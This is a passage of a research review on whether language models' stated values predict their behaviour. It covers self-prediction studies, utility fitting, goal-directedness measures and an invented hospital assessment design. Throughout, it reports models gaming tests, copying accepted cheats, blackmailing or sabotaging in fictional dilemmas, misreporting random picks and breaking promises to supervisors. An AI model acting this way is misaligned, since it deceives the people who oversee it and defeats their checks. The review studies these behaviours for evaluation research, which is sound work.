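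The researchers also asked models about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answers about itself contain information specific to that model, they should predict its behaviour better than its general answers do. The table shows average correlations with measured behaviour across 12 model versions from six companies.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
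| Its answer about AI in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

On some tests, most of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model, so self-knowledge could have improved a model's predictions. Yet a model's answers matched its own behaviour hardly any better than they matched other models' behaviour. Asking models about themselves rather than about AI in general did clearly lower their predictions of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points.

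The correlations measure how well a model predicts where it will misbehave more and where less. A model could predict this poorly and still be right that it rarely misbehaves. But the flattering bias affects that broader claim too. Larger models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge. *AgentHabit* (2026) reports a similar result for everyday tasks. It asked 14 models about 23 habits, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements, and their answers only partly matched their usual behaviour.

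Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from text how AI assistants behave, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. The researchers also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

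### Fitting a utility function

Researchers can offer a model many pairs of outcomes and work out a ranking from its choices, instead of asking it to describe its values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. Each prompt described two states of the world, labelled A and B, and the model had to answer with the letter of the one it preferred.

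The researchers then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

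Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

Suppose the three outcomes are a town getting a library, the model receiving a kayak, and the model receiving a parrot. The model chooses the library over the kayak 84% of the time and the kayak over the parrot 69% of the time. For simplicity, let every variance be 0.5, so the denominator is 1. Only differences between utilities matter, so we can set the parrot's utility to 0. Φ(0.5) is 69%, so the kayak's utility is 0.5. Φ(1) is 84%, so the library's utility is 1 higher than the kayak's, or 1.5.

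From these numbers, the model should choose the library over the parrot Φ(1.5), or 93%, of the time in the remaining comparison. If it does, one scale accounts for all three comparisons. If it usually chooses the parrot, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of three numbers can reproduce them.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers conclude that models develop value systems as they get larger, and that some of these value systems are disturbing. For example, some models ranked the existence of AI systems above the wellbeing of people.

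A model might also choose an outcome because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found large biases of this kind in several of their 20 models. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and combine the answers, so a model that always answers A is recorded as choosing each outcome 50% of the time. This keeps the bias from favouring either outcome, but a model that considers the two outcomes equally good would get the same result.

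Prompt wording also has an effect. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts in five ways, the questionnaire scores changed more than the choices between responses did.

Controlling for wording and order doesn't remove all the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models pairs of items in four wordings and both orders, with randomly assigned labels. They used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model prefers the library to the kayak 84% of the time, and prefers the kayak to the parrot, it should prefer the library to the parrot at least 84% of the time. A rate of 75% would violate this rule without creating a cycle.

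Violations of transitivity were more common than random variation around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. When GPT-OSS 20B decided whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself, much as majority votes can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one did. However, OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order, so several rankings may reflect patchy knowledge rather than several sets of values. Gemma 4 31B, the largest model of its family in the study, needed only one ranking for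 the moral dilemmas.

### Will a model work for what it prefers?

A coherent ranking could still influence nothing except the answers used to build it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

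Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. Work written under a direct appeal for strong effort won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could have done better. The promised outcome did have some effect, since judges preferred the work only 40.5% of the time when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful.

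Preferences had more influence in other experiments. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would get for itself.

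Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made the choice more consequential by having each model carry out the task it picked. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, with other features equal, a model would pick such a question about one time in seven. A model can avoid these questions without lying, so a survey of its answers would not reveal the pattern.

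In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a more direct conflict between what a model says and what it does. They asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one case, the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate down until it reached 36 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, it repeatedly claimed to be giving its honest estimate while making these revisions.

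In another of their tests, models first rated leisure activities. Then, in a separate conversation, a user asked them to pick one of two activities at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked activities they had rated highly, so their stated preferences predicted their behavior. They mostly presented the picks as random, which was false. The biases were often small, and the researchers designed many of the tests around Claude models, so the results don't rank companies fairly.

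### What is a stated value?

These findings are easier to interpret with three accounts of what a model produces when it states a value:

- It is text that a person or an AI assistant might write in reply to the question. On this account, answers should follow the wording of the question and fit assistants in general, with no special connection to this model's conduct.
- It is the voice of a character that the model has learned to play. Words and conduct should then change together when training changes the character, and both may change when a situation calls up a different character.
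- It is a report of the model's stable priorities. The report should fit this model better than others, and the priorities should hold across wordings, settings and roles, even at some cost.

The text account explains well Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models described assistants in general about as accurately as they described themselves. It also explains why a persona prompt could change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its behaviour. It explains less well why models' ratings of leisure activities predicted their picks in a separate conversation that did not ask about preferences. A supporter could reply that the same learned associations shaped both the ratings and the picks. But the more of a model's behaviour those associations shape, the less the text account differs from the other two.

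The evidence that models have stable priorities is mixed. Utilities fitted to a model's choices are consistent enough to predict new choices, and some preferences affect what a model does even when it is not prompted to express them. But a model's reports give almost no advantage in predicting its own behaviour, and its favourite outcomes did not make it write better essays.

The character account predicts that the AI's name should matter. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a fictional story in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had another name than when it was called Claude. If the model's priorities belonged to the whole network, the name should not have made a difference. The model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the character Anthropic had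 trained gave only partial protection.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". They take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the character. The results of the persona prompts in *The Personality Illusion* are hard for the character account to explain, because a model that had taken on an agreeable character should have yielded more often. Perhaps a few adjectives change only how a model describes itself, while months of training change more. That is a reasonable reply, but the account would be hard to refute if its supporters could explain every mismatch by saying that the model played the character imperfectly.

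### Training that changes words and conduct

Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to talk well about ethics made it behave better, which suggests that what a model says and how it acts are connected. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured behaviour with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

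Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model had no tools and faced no temptation itself in these conversations, yet the training reduced its misconduct in the fictional dilemmas to about the same level with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct than models trained on the dilemmas themselves. The quality of the advice was critical. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's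 statement of how Claude should act and why, misconduct was 19%.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In smaller experiments, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The experimental models that knew the constitution better also answered open questions about values better and blackmailed less. Such a link would make stated values useful evidence of how a model will act, but the amount of training may have caused both improvements. A model that had only learned to recite the constitution might score well on the questions and behave no better. The tests also covered a limited set of fictional situations, and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training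 often generalises poorly.

Training can also make words and conduct worse together. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is marked, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to do this during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. As it learned to cheat, it did worse on every test of misalignment at about the same time. The tests included ordinary questions in conversation, opportunities for blackmail, and a realistic programming job that it could sabotage. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of misconduct leads to misconduct of many kinds.

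Adding one line to the training instructions, saying that reward hacking was acceptable, could largely prevent the model from becoming misaligned in other ways as it learned the hacks. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that the model had learned from its pretraining text that cheating and other misconduct go together. Permission to hack breaks that association. This fits the character account well, since an assistant that cheats against the rules is a different character from one that does what the instructions allow. Anyone defending the text account would have to explain why a sentence about permission affects later sabotage.

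These results differ from EVR's case. He could still answer moral questions well after an injury ruined his judgement, and nobody would expect more practice at giving advice to have repaired it. A model's advice and actions are more closely related, because it acts by writing. The same network that would answer a question about whether to send an email also writes the command to send it, as a string of tokens. Training that changes how the network does one can easily change how it does the other.

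But sharing a network doesn't guarantee that good conduct will carry over from conversation to action. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of the training for good conduct used conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues now think the lack of training with tools was largely responsible for the blackmail, because the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. In the research on emergent misalignment, standard safety training likewise left models that seemed safe in conversation but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. Their behavior resembles EVR's, but he lost an ability through injury, whereas the models had never learned to apply theirs when carrying out tasks.

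### The same model in different company

A model's conduct can also change without a change in its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all copies of released models working on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

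When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents who saw in this record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% then cheated. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated.

In teams, 33% of agents cheated even before anyone had submitted anything. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Adding the sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked alone with an empty record. When teams with an empty record weren't given the sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

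An accepted cheat might spread because acceptance looks like permission or because the cheat shows other agents what to do, and there is evidence for both. When the only change to the record was a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But the agents that still copied the cheat can't have been relying on approval alone. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

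Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat on later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Most of the effect seems to have come from the earlier conversation, which makes sense because the model itself had not changed.

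Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. A single planted cheater was enough for cheating to spread. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Three rounds after the first measurement, the share of cheats had risen from 11% to 30%, but it stayed at 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, every agent in the networks followed the rule.

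The experiments did not include questions about the agents' values. If gpt-5.6-luna had said that it follows rules against cheating, that would have been roughly true when it worked alone but badly wrong after it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Following such rules was not one of its values as defined here, because it did not prioritize them consistently across situations.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This is better evidence of a stable priority than any questionnaire answer, though every task was the same type of programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It also does not show that all Claude models would resist. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5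 did.

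## What would show that a model has a goal?

Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments because it has a goal of producing code that works, or because training left it with a narrow habit of reporting such tests. Both explanations fit everything it did there, but they lead to different predictions about other kinds of work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known example of this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program collected it reliably, but it had learned to run to the right, not to look for coins. If the coin was somewhere else, the program could run straight past it.

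### Three standards

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. By this standard, a thermostat has a goal, because we can predict when it will switch on by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees.

The main objection is that we can invent a goal to fit anything. We could say that a stone rolling downhill wants to reach the bottom, or that a program printing random letters wants to print exactly those letters. A supporter of Dennett can reply that these goals don't help us predict anything. Gravity already accounts for the stone's motion, and we can't specify the program's goal until it has printed the letters.

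The coin program is a harder case. Assuming that it wanted coins led to correct predictions on every training level but wrong ones elsewhere. The supporter can fairly reply that "it wants to go right" was always the better description, because it holds on more levels. But this means we need to see a system in new circumstances before we can tell which goal to attribute to it.

The causal view defines a system as having a goal if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. The coin program fails this test because it would keep moving right even if that no longer led to the coin. A thermostat fails too, because if it controlled an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would still switch the machine on whenever the room got cold. The causal standard is therefore close to the definition of agency, which requires a system to choose actions for their expected effect.

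However, a system can have a goal without knowing that the effects of its actions have changed. Suppose a software update makes the "hold" button on a ward's ordering system send the order immediately. Even a model that was trying to protect patients would keep pressing "hold" until it found out. Researchers can answer this objection by telling the model about the change or letting it discover the change itself. But if it adapts only after extensive retraining, they may have given it a new goal instead of revealing the old one.

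On the third view, a system has a goal only if some internal state represents the outcome and drives its actions. It is hard to know what an internal state represents. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity. They assumed that sparse feedback during training produces such networks and frequent feedback does not, so the classifier might have learned to recognise the kind of training instead. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such probes depend on how researchers interpret the internal states.

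A state can also represent an outcome without affecting behaviour. EVR could describe what an action would probably lead to, yet he didn't act on what he knew. The best test is to alter the state and see whether behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who found patterns in Claude Fable 5 that represented its grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. Suppressing those patterns changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. The patterns therefore influenced what the model did, but a model could use information about its grader for several purposes.

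### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume it pursues a certain goal than if we assume it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can see where the cheese is. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. To score it, we need forecasts of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. Even a clumsy mouse can want cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues use a family of forecasts, one for each possible level of success, rather than a single forecast that the mouse always succeeds. Each forecast assumes its level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, which is why the name includes "maximum entropy".

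The score comes from the forecast in this family that predicts best:

MEG = max over forecasts of E[ Σ (ln p(action) − ln(1/n)) ]

Here p(action) is the probability that the forecast gave to the action the mouse took, n is the number of actions available, Σ adds up the decisions, and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. For this mouse, the best forecast is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.9:

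- The forecast's average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.
- Random choice between two actions gives ln 0.5 = −0.693.
- The difference is 0.368, or about 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

A more confident forecast would do worse. If we predicted that the mouse would go towards the cheese 99% of the time, the difference would be only 0.22, because the forecast would be penalised heavily for each wrong turn. A mouse that never went the wrong way would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that wandered at random would score zero. A mouse that went the right way 90% of the time would score just over half the maximum, so the score is not a success rate.

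A mouse that ran away from the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because we could predict its movements from the cheese equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that such cases could be marked with a minus sign. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions. Ten separate choices like this one would give a score of 3.7 out of a possible 6.9, so we can't directly compare scores from tasks of different lengths.

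The strength of the evidence for a goal also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues placed a program in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the best possible behaviour fell as the target grew. This makes sense if the score measures evidence of aiming, because a larger target is easier to hit without aiming at it.

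This measure is hard to apply to language models. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal very little. The goal has to concern something beyond the text, such as whether a patient receives a safe dose. Researchers also need to be able to test other behaviour in the same environment, and the calculation may be impractical if the environment is large. Fitting utilities to a model's verbal choices avoids these problems, but only because this method doesn't measure what the model does.

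### Which goal is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any piece, or the protein in it, and it might want to eat now or store the cheese for later. It would run down the corridor the same way for any of these goals, and we could keep dividing them more finely without limit. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a chosen model of the situation fits the system, and is not a property of the system alone.

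A mathematical result by MacDermott and colleagues supports part of this objection. If an action is connected to a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. For example, a mouse that needs cheese to survive the winter will look at least as determined to get cheese as to survive. We can't tell from its behaviour which of the two it wants for its own sake.

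The objection is weaker against a comparison between two particular goals. If we want to know whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese or any piece, we can put down a second piece that is closer. The answer then depends on what the mouse does, though we still choose which question to ask. For a model that orders drugs, it matters a great deal whether the model is trying to keep patients safe or to keep its error reports low, but it may not matter whether it is trying to keep patients safe this week or this month.

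Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection concerns groups. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation can quickly become unmanageable. This is a practical limit on the formula because many models now work in teams, but researchers can still change something in a team's situation and record what happens.

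### Lack of skill or lack of pursuit?

A model may fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate the two by measuring a model's skills first, then comparing its performance on a larger task with what those skills should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result its skills allow − random result)

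In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging several readings reduces the error. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error falls from 0.8 centimetres with one reading to 0.4 with the average of four.

To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers separately had it estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose this builder's towers average 17 centimetres and random pairs average 15. A model whose towers average 16 scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. Now suppose another model measures worse, so its simulated builder averages only 16. If the model's own towers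 also average 16, it scores 1, because it has done as well as its measuring ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. This resembles goal neglect, in which people could state a rule they were failing to follow. The cause may be different, since developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly.

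Urging a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. Conversation length didn't explain the shortfall in measuring. The models' written reasoning nearly always showed they knew how to approach the task.

The method assumes that a short task reveals a model's full skill. If a model also makes little effort on the short task, the researchers will underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also tests only goals that the prompt supplies. The imaginary program that plans bus routes could get a perfect score on each official's task without having a lasting goal of its own.

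### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a goal that nobody had put in the prompt, which they called reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition combines the causal and internal standards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users and developers want, so a reward-seeking model usually behaves like one that serves users.

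The researchers separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents had the preferences the other way round. Code works equally well with either, so neither choice was better in itself. The measure is:

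grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. The documents have to state both parties' preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

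The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, since the model might then have simply imitated it. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model might recognise the conflict as a test. In one trial that did put them in the prompt, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

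In a further test, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a programming task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
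|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended heavily on what it believed would score well, so neither honesty nor finishing the task was a stable goal for it. An evaluator who saw only the 9% figure might have judged this model more honest than the early version. Models showed a similar pattern when they had to choose whether to falsify a report to regulators.

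Two checks support the method. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model did. They also tested a version trained by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, in a way that led it to cheat by editing its tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15.

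The o3 result comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may be less reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the method needs further adjustment. They had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results.

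The method also can't show why a model seeks reward. The model might seek a high score as an end in itself or as a way to avoid being modified. As with the mouse and the winter, both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as satisfying the grader serves both.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. They want to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can deal with the cause. Variety in the training may be one such pressure. In a simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it can dominate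 by the end of training even if it was very unlikely at the start.

Training on varied problems might favor working out what the grader checks over habits that suit one type of problem. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice problems of a single type. A habit that suits that type, such as checking for negative numbers, can earn reward on all 1,000, so training strengthens it 1,000 times. If the problems are instead split evenly among 100 types, each such habit helps with only ten. Working out what the grader checks helps with all 1,000 in both cases.

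Trying to give users what they want would also help across all the types of task, so variety favours reward-seeking over helpfulness only if the grader also makes mistakes. If the grader accepts faulty code on 50 of the problems, a model that aims to pass its checks can earn reward on those 50 without solving them, while a helpful model has to solve them. The quality of graders would therefore matter as much as the variety of tasks.

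### One model in several settings

The coin program shows how the same behaviour can pass a test in one setting and fail it in another. Suppose the game is simplified to one choice between left and right, and the program always goes right. If the coin is always on the right, the program reaches it every time and gets the maximum MEG score of 0.69. If the coin is on the left half the time, the program reaches it half the time and scores zero. The program scores well in the first setting because a fixed habit of going right produces the same actions there as pursuing coins.

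A model may also pursue a goal only in some settings. Several of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested got full marks for dividing blocks of known height into two equal towers, but scored lower when they first had to do the tedious work of measuring the blocks. If the test had required only thought, these models would have looked fully committed to their goal.

A model may also consider different things in different settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but reason about its grader when a task resembles the ones it trained on. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations. In their own results, the rise during o3's training was clear on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included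 a moral dilemma. The models may have been less inclined to seek reward in those tasks, or less likely to recall what they had learned from the documents.

The same applies to good conduct. Claude Opus 5.5's honesty about faulty tests is only weak evidence of how it would handle a hospital ward's drug orders, where the shortcuts are different and may look nothing like cheating.

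## How can an alignment assessment separate what a model says from what it pursues?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two language models to manage the drug orders on a ward and to report, after each shift, how many doses were late. The hospital asks both models whether they would ever leave a late dose out of the report, and both reply that honesty comes first. The hospital can't tell from these answers what either model would do if reporting fewer late doses made its work look better.

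Neuropsychologists separated language from reasoning by finding patients who had lost one and kept the other. An assessor can similarly change a task's wording and its incentives independently. Conduct that depends on how the task is described should change when the assessor rewrites only the instructions, and conduct that depends on what the model stands to gain should change when the assessor alters only the rewards.

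### Four versions of one task

In this invented example, the assessor builds a simulated hospital ward where a few doses of medication are late on every shift. Half the instructions are value-laden, telling the model that patients trust the ward and that an honest count keeps them safe. The other half are neutral and ask only for the number of late doses.

The model can also open a page that explains how the hospital will score its work. On half of the shifts, an accurate report raises the score. On the rest, each late dose in the report lowers the score, and according to the page, nobody checks the count. The two kinds of wording and two kinds of incentive make four versions of the task (a crossed design). The table shows how often each model reports honestly.

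| Wording | Does honesty pay? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | Yes | 96% | 95% |
| Value-laden | No | 94% | 55% |
| Neutral | Yes | 60% | 93% |
| Neutral | No | 58% | 52% |

The assessor can summarise the results with two differences:

effect of wording = average with value-laden wording − average with neutral wording

effect of incentives = average when honesty pays − average when it doesn't

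For model A, the effect of wording is 95 − 59 = 36 points, and the effect of incentives is 78 − 76 = 2 points. For model B, the effect of wording is 75 − 72.5 = 2.5 points, and the effect of incentives is 94 − 53.5 = 40.5 points.

With value-laden wording and a reward for honesty, the two models look almost identical. An assessor who used only that version, or only the interview, would have no reason to prefer either one. Yet the hospital would need to handle them differently. A reminder about patients' trust would raise A's rate to about 95% whether or not honesty was rewarded. The same reminder would hardly change B, so someone would have to check B's counts against the records. Neither model values honesty as a standing priority, since a model that did would score highly in all four versions.

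Averages can hide an important pattern. Suppose a third model scores 95, 93, 94 and 50. It is honest unless the wording is neutral and it has no incentive to be honest. The average effects, 22 points for wording and 23 for incentive, might instead suggest that each has a moderate influence everywhere. Routine paperwork that nobody checks may combine neutral wording with no incentive for honesty, so the assessor should look at all four scores.

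Testing both A and B also helps with the problem Teuber raised about patients. With only A's results, a critic could say that the new wording was a big change and the new incentive a trivial one. B's results show that the incentive is strong enough to change a model's behaviour. But A may not have noticed the incentive, since it may never have opened the scoring page.

### Could something else explain the numbers?

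An honest model may miss late doses because it searches the records badly. To check this, the assessor can ask each model to count late doses when nothing depends on the number. If A counts correctly 99% of the time with either wording, a lack of skill doesn't explain its lower scores. If A counts correctly only 62% of the time with neutral wording, most of the 36-point effect may come from misunderstanding the request or searching less carefully.

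This check should include a full shift's work as well as a short counting exercise, since Everitt and colleagues found that models measured blocks less carefully when measuring was part of a larger task. The direction of the errors also matters, because a careless model should sometimes report too many late doses, while a model protecting its score should mostly report too few, and only when a low number improves that score.

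Repeating the test reduces the influence of chance. With 200 independent runs of each version, chance would typically shift each effect by about three points, so effects of 36 and 40.5 would be clear, while effects of 2 and 2.5 could easily be due to chance. But if every run uses the same instructions, one odd phrase could produce most of the difference. It would be better to have several people write ten value-laden and ten neutral versions, then check whether the effect appears across most of them.

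Paraphrasing a prompt can also change what the model believes about the incentives. In Vaid's experiments, many more agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The sentence looks like ordinary background, but it contains information about what will earn approval. Similarly, a model might infer from instructions that praise honesty that the grader rewards honesty. A could then be seeking reward, even though its results suggest that it responds to moral language.

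The scoring page helps separate these explanations. With value-laden wording, A still reported honestly 94% of the time when the page listed a point penalty for honesty. If A read the page and treated it as true, it wasn't simply following the score. The assessor can test whether it did by using the page to reward something harmless, such as listing drugs alphabetically. If A starts listing them that way, it probably reads the page and responds to at least some of its contents. If it doesn't, the small incentive effect is weak evidence about A's honesty, because the score may not influence A at all. Højmark and colleagues used a similar harmless choice, between two kinds of quotation mark, to detect reward-seeking.

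### From interviews to tasks with consequences

An interview can still show the hospital whether a model understands what an honest report is, and it can cover hundreds of situations in the time it takes to build one simulated ward. A bad answer is more informative than a good one. If a model says it would hide late doses to protect its score, the hospital has a reason to investigate, even though the model might never do it, whereas a model that says it wouldn't hide them may only be describing how assistants are supposed to behave.

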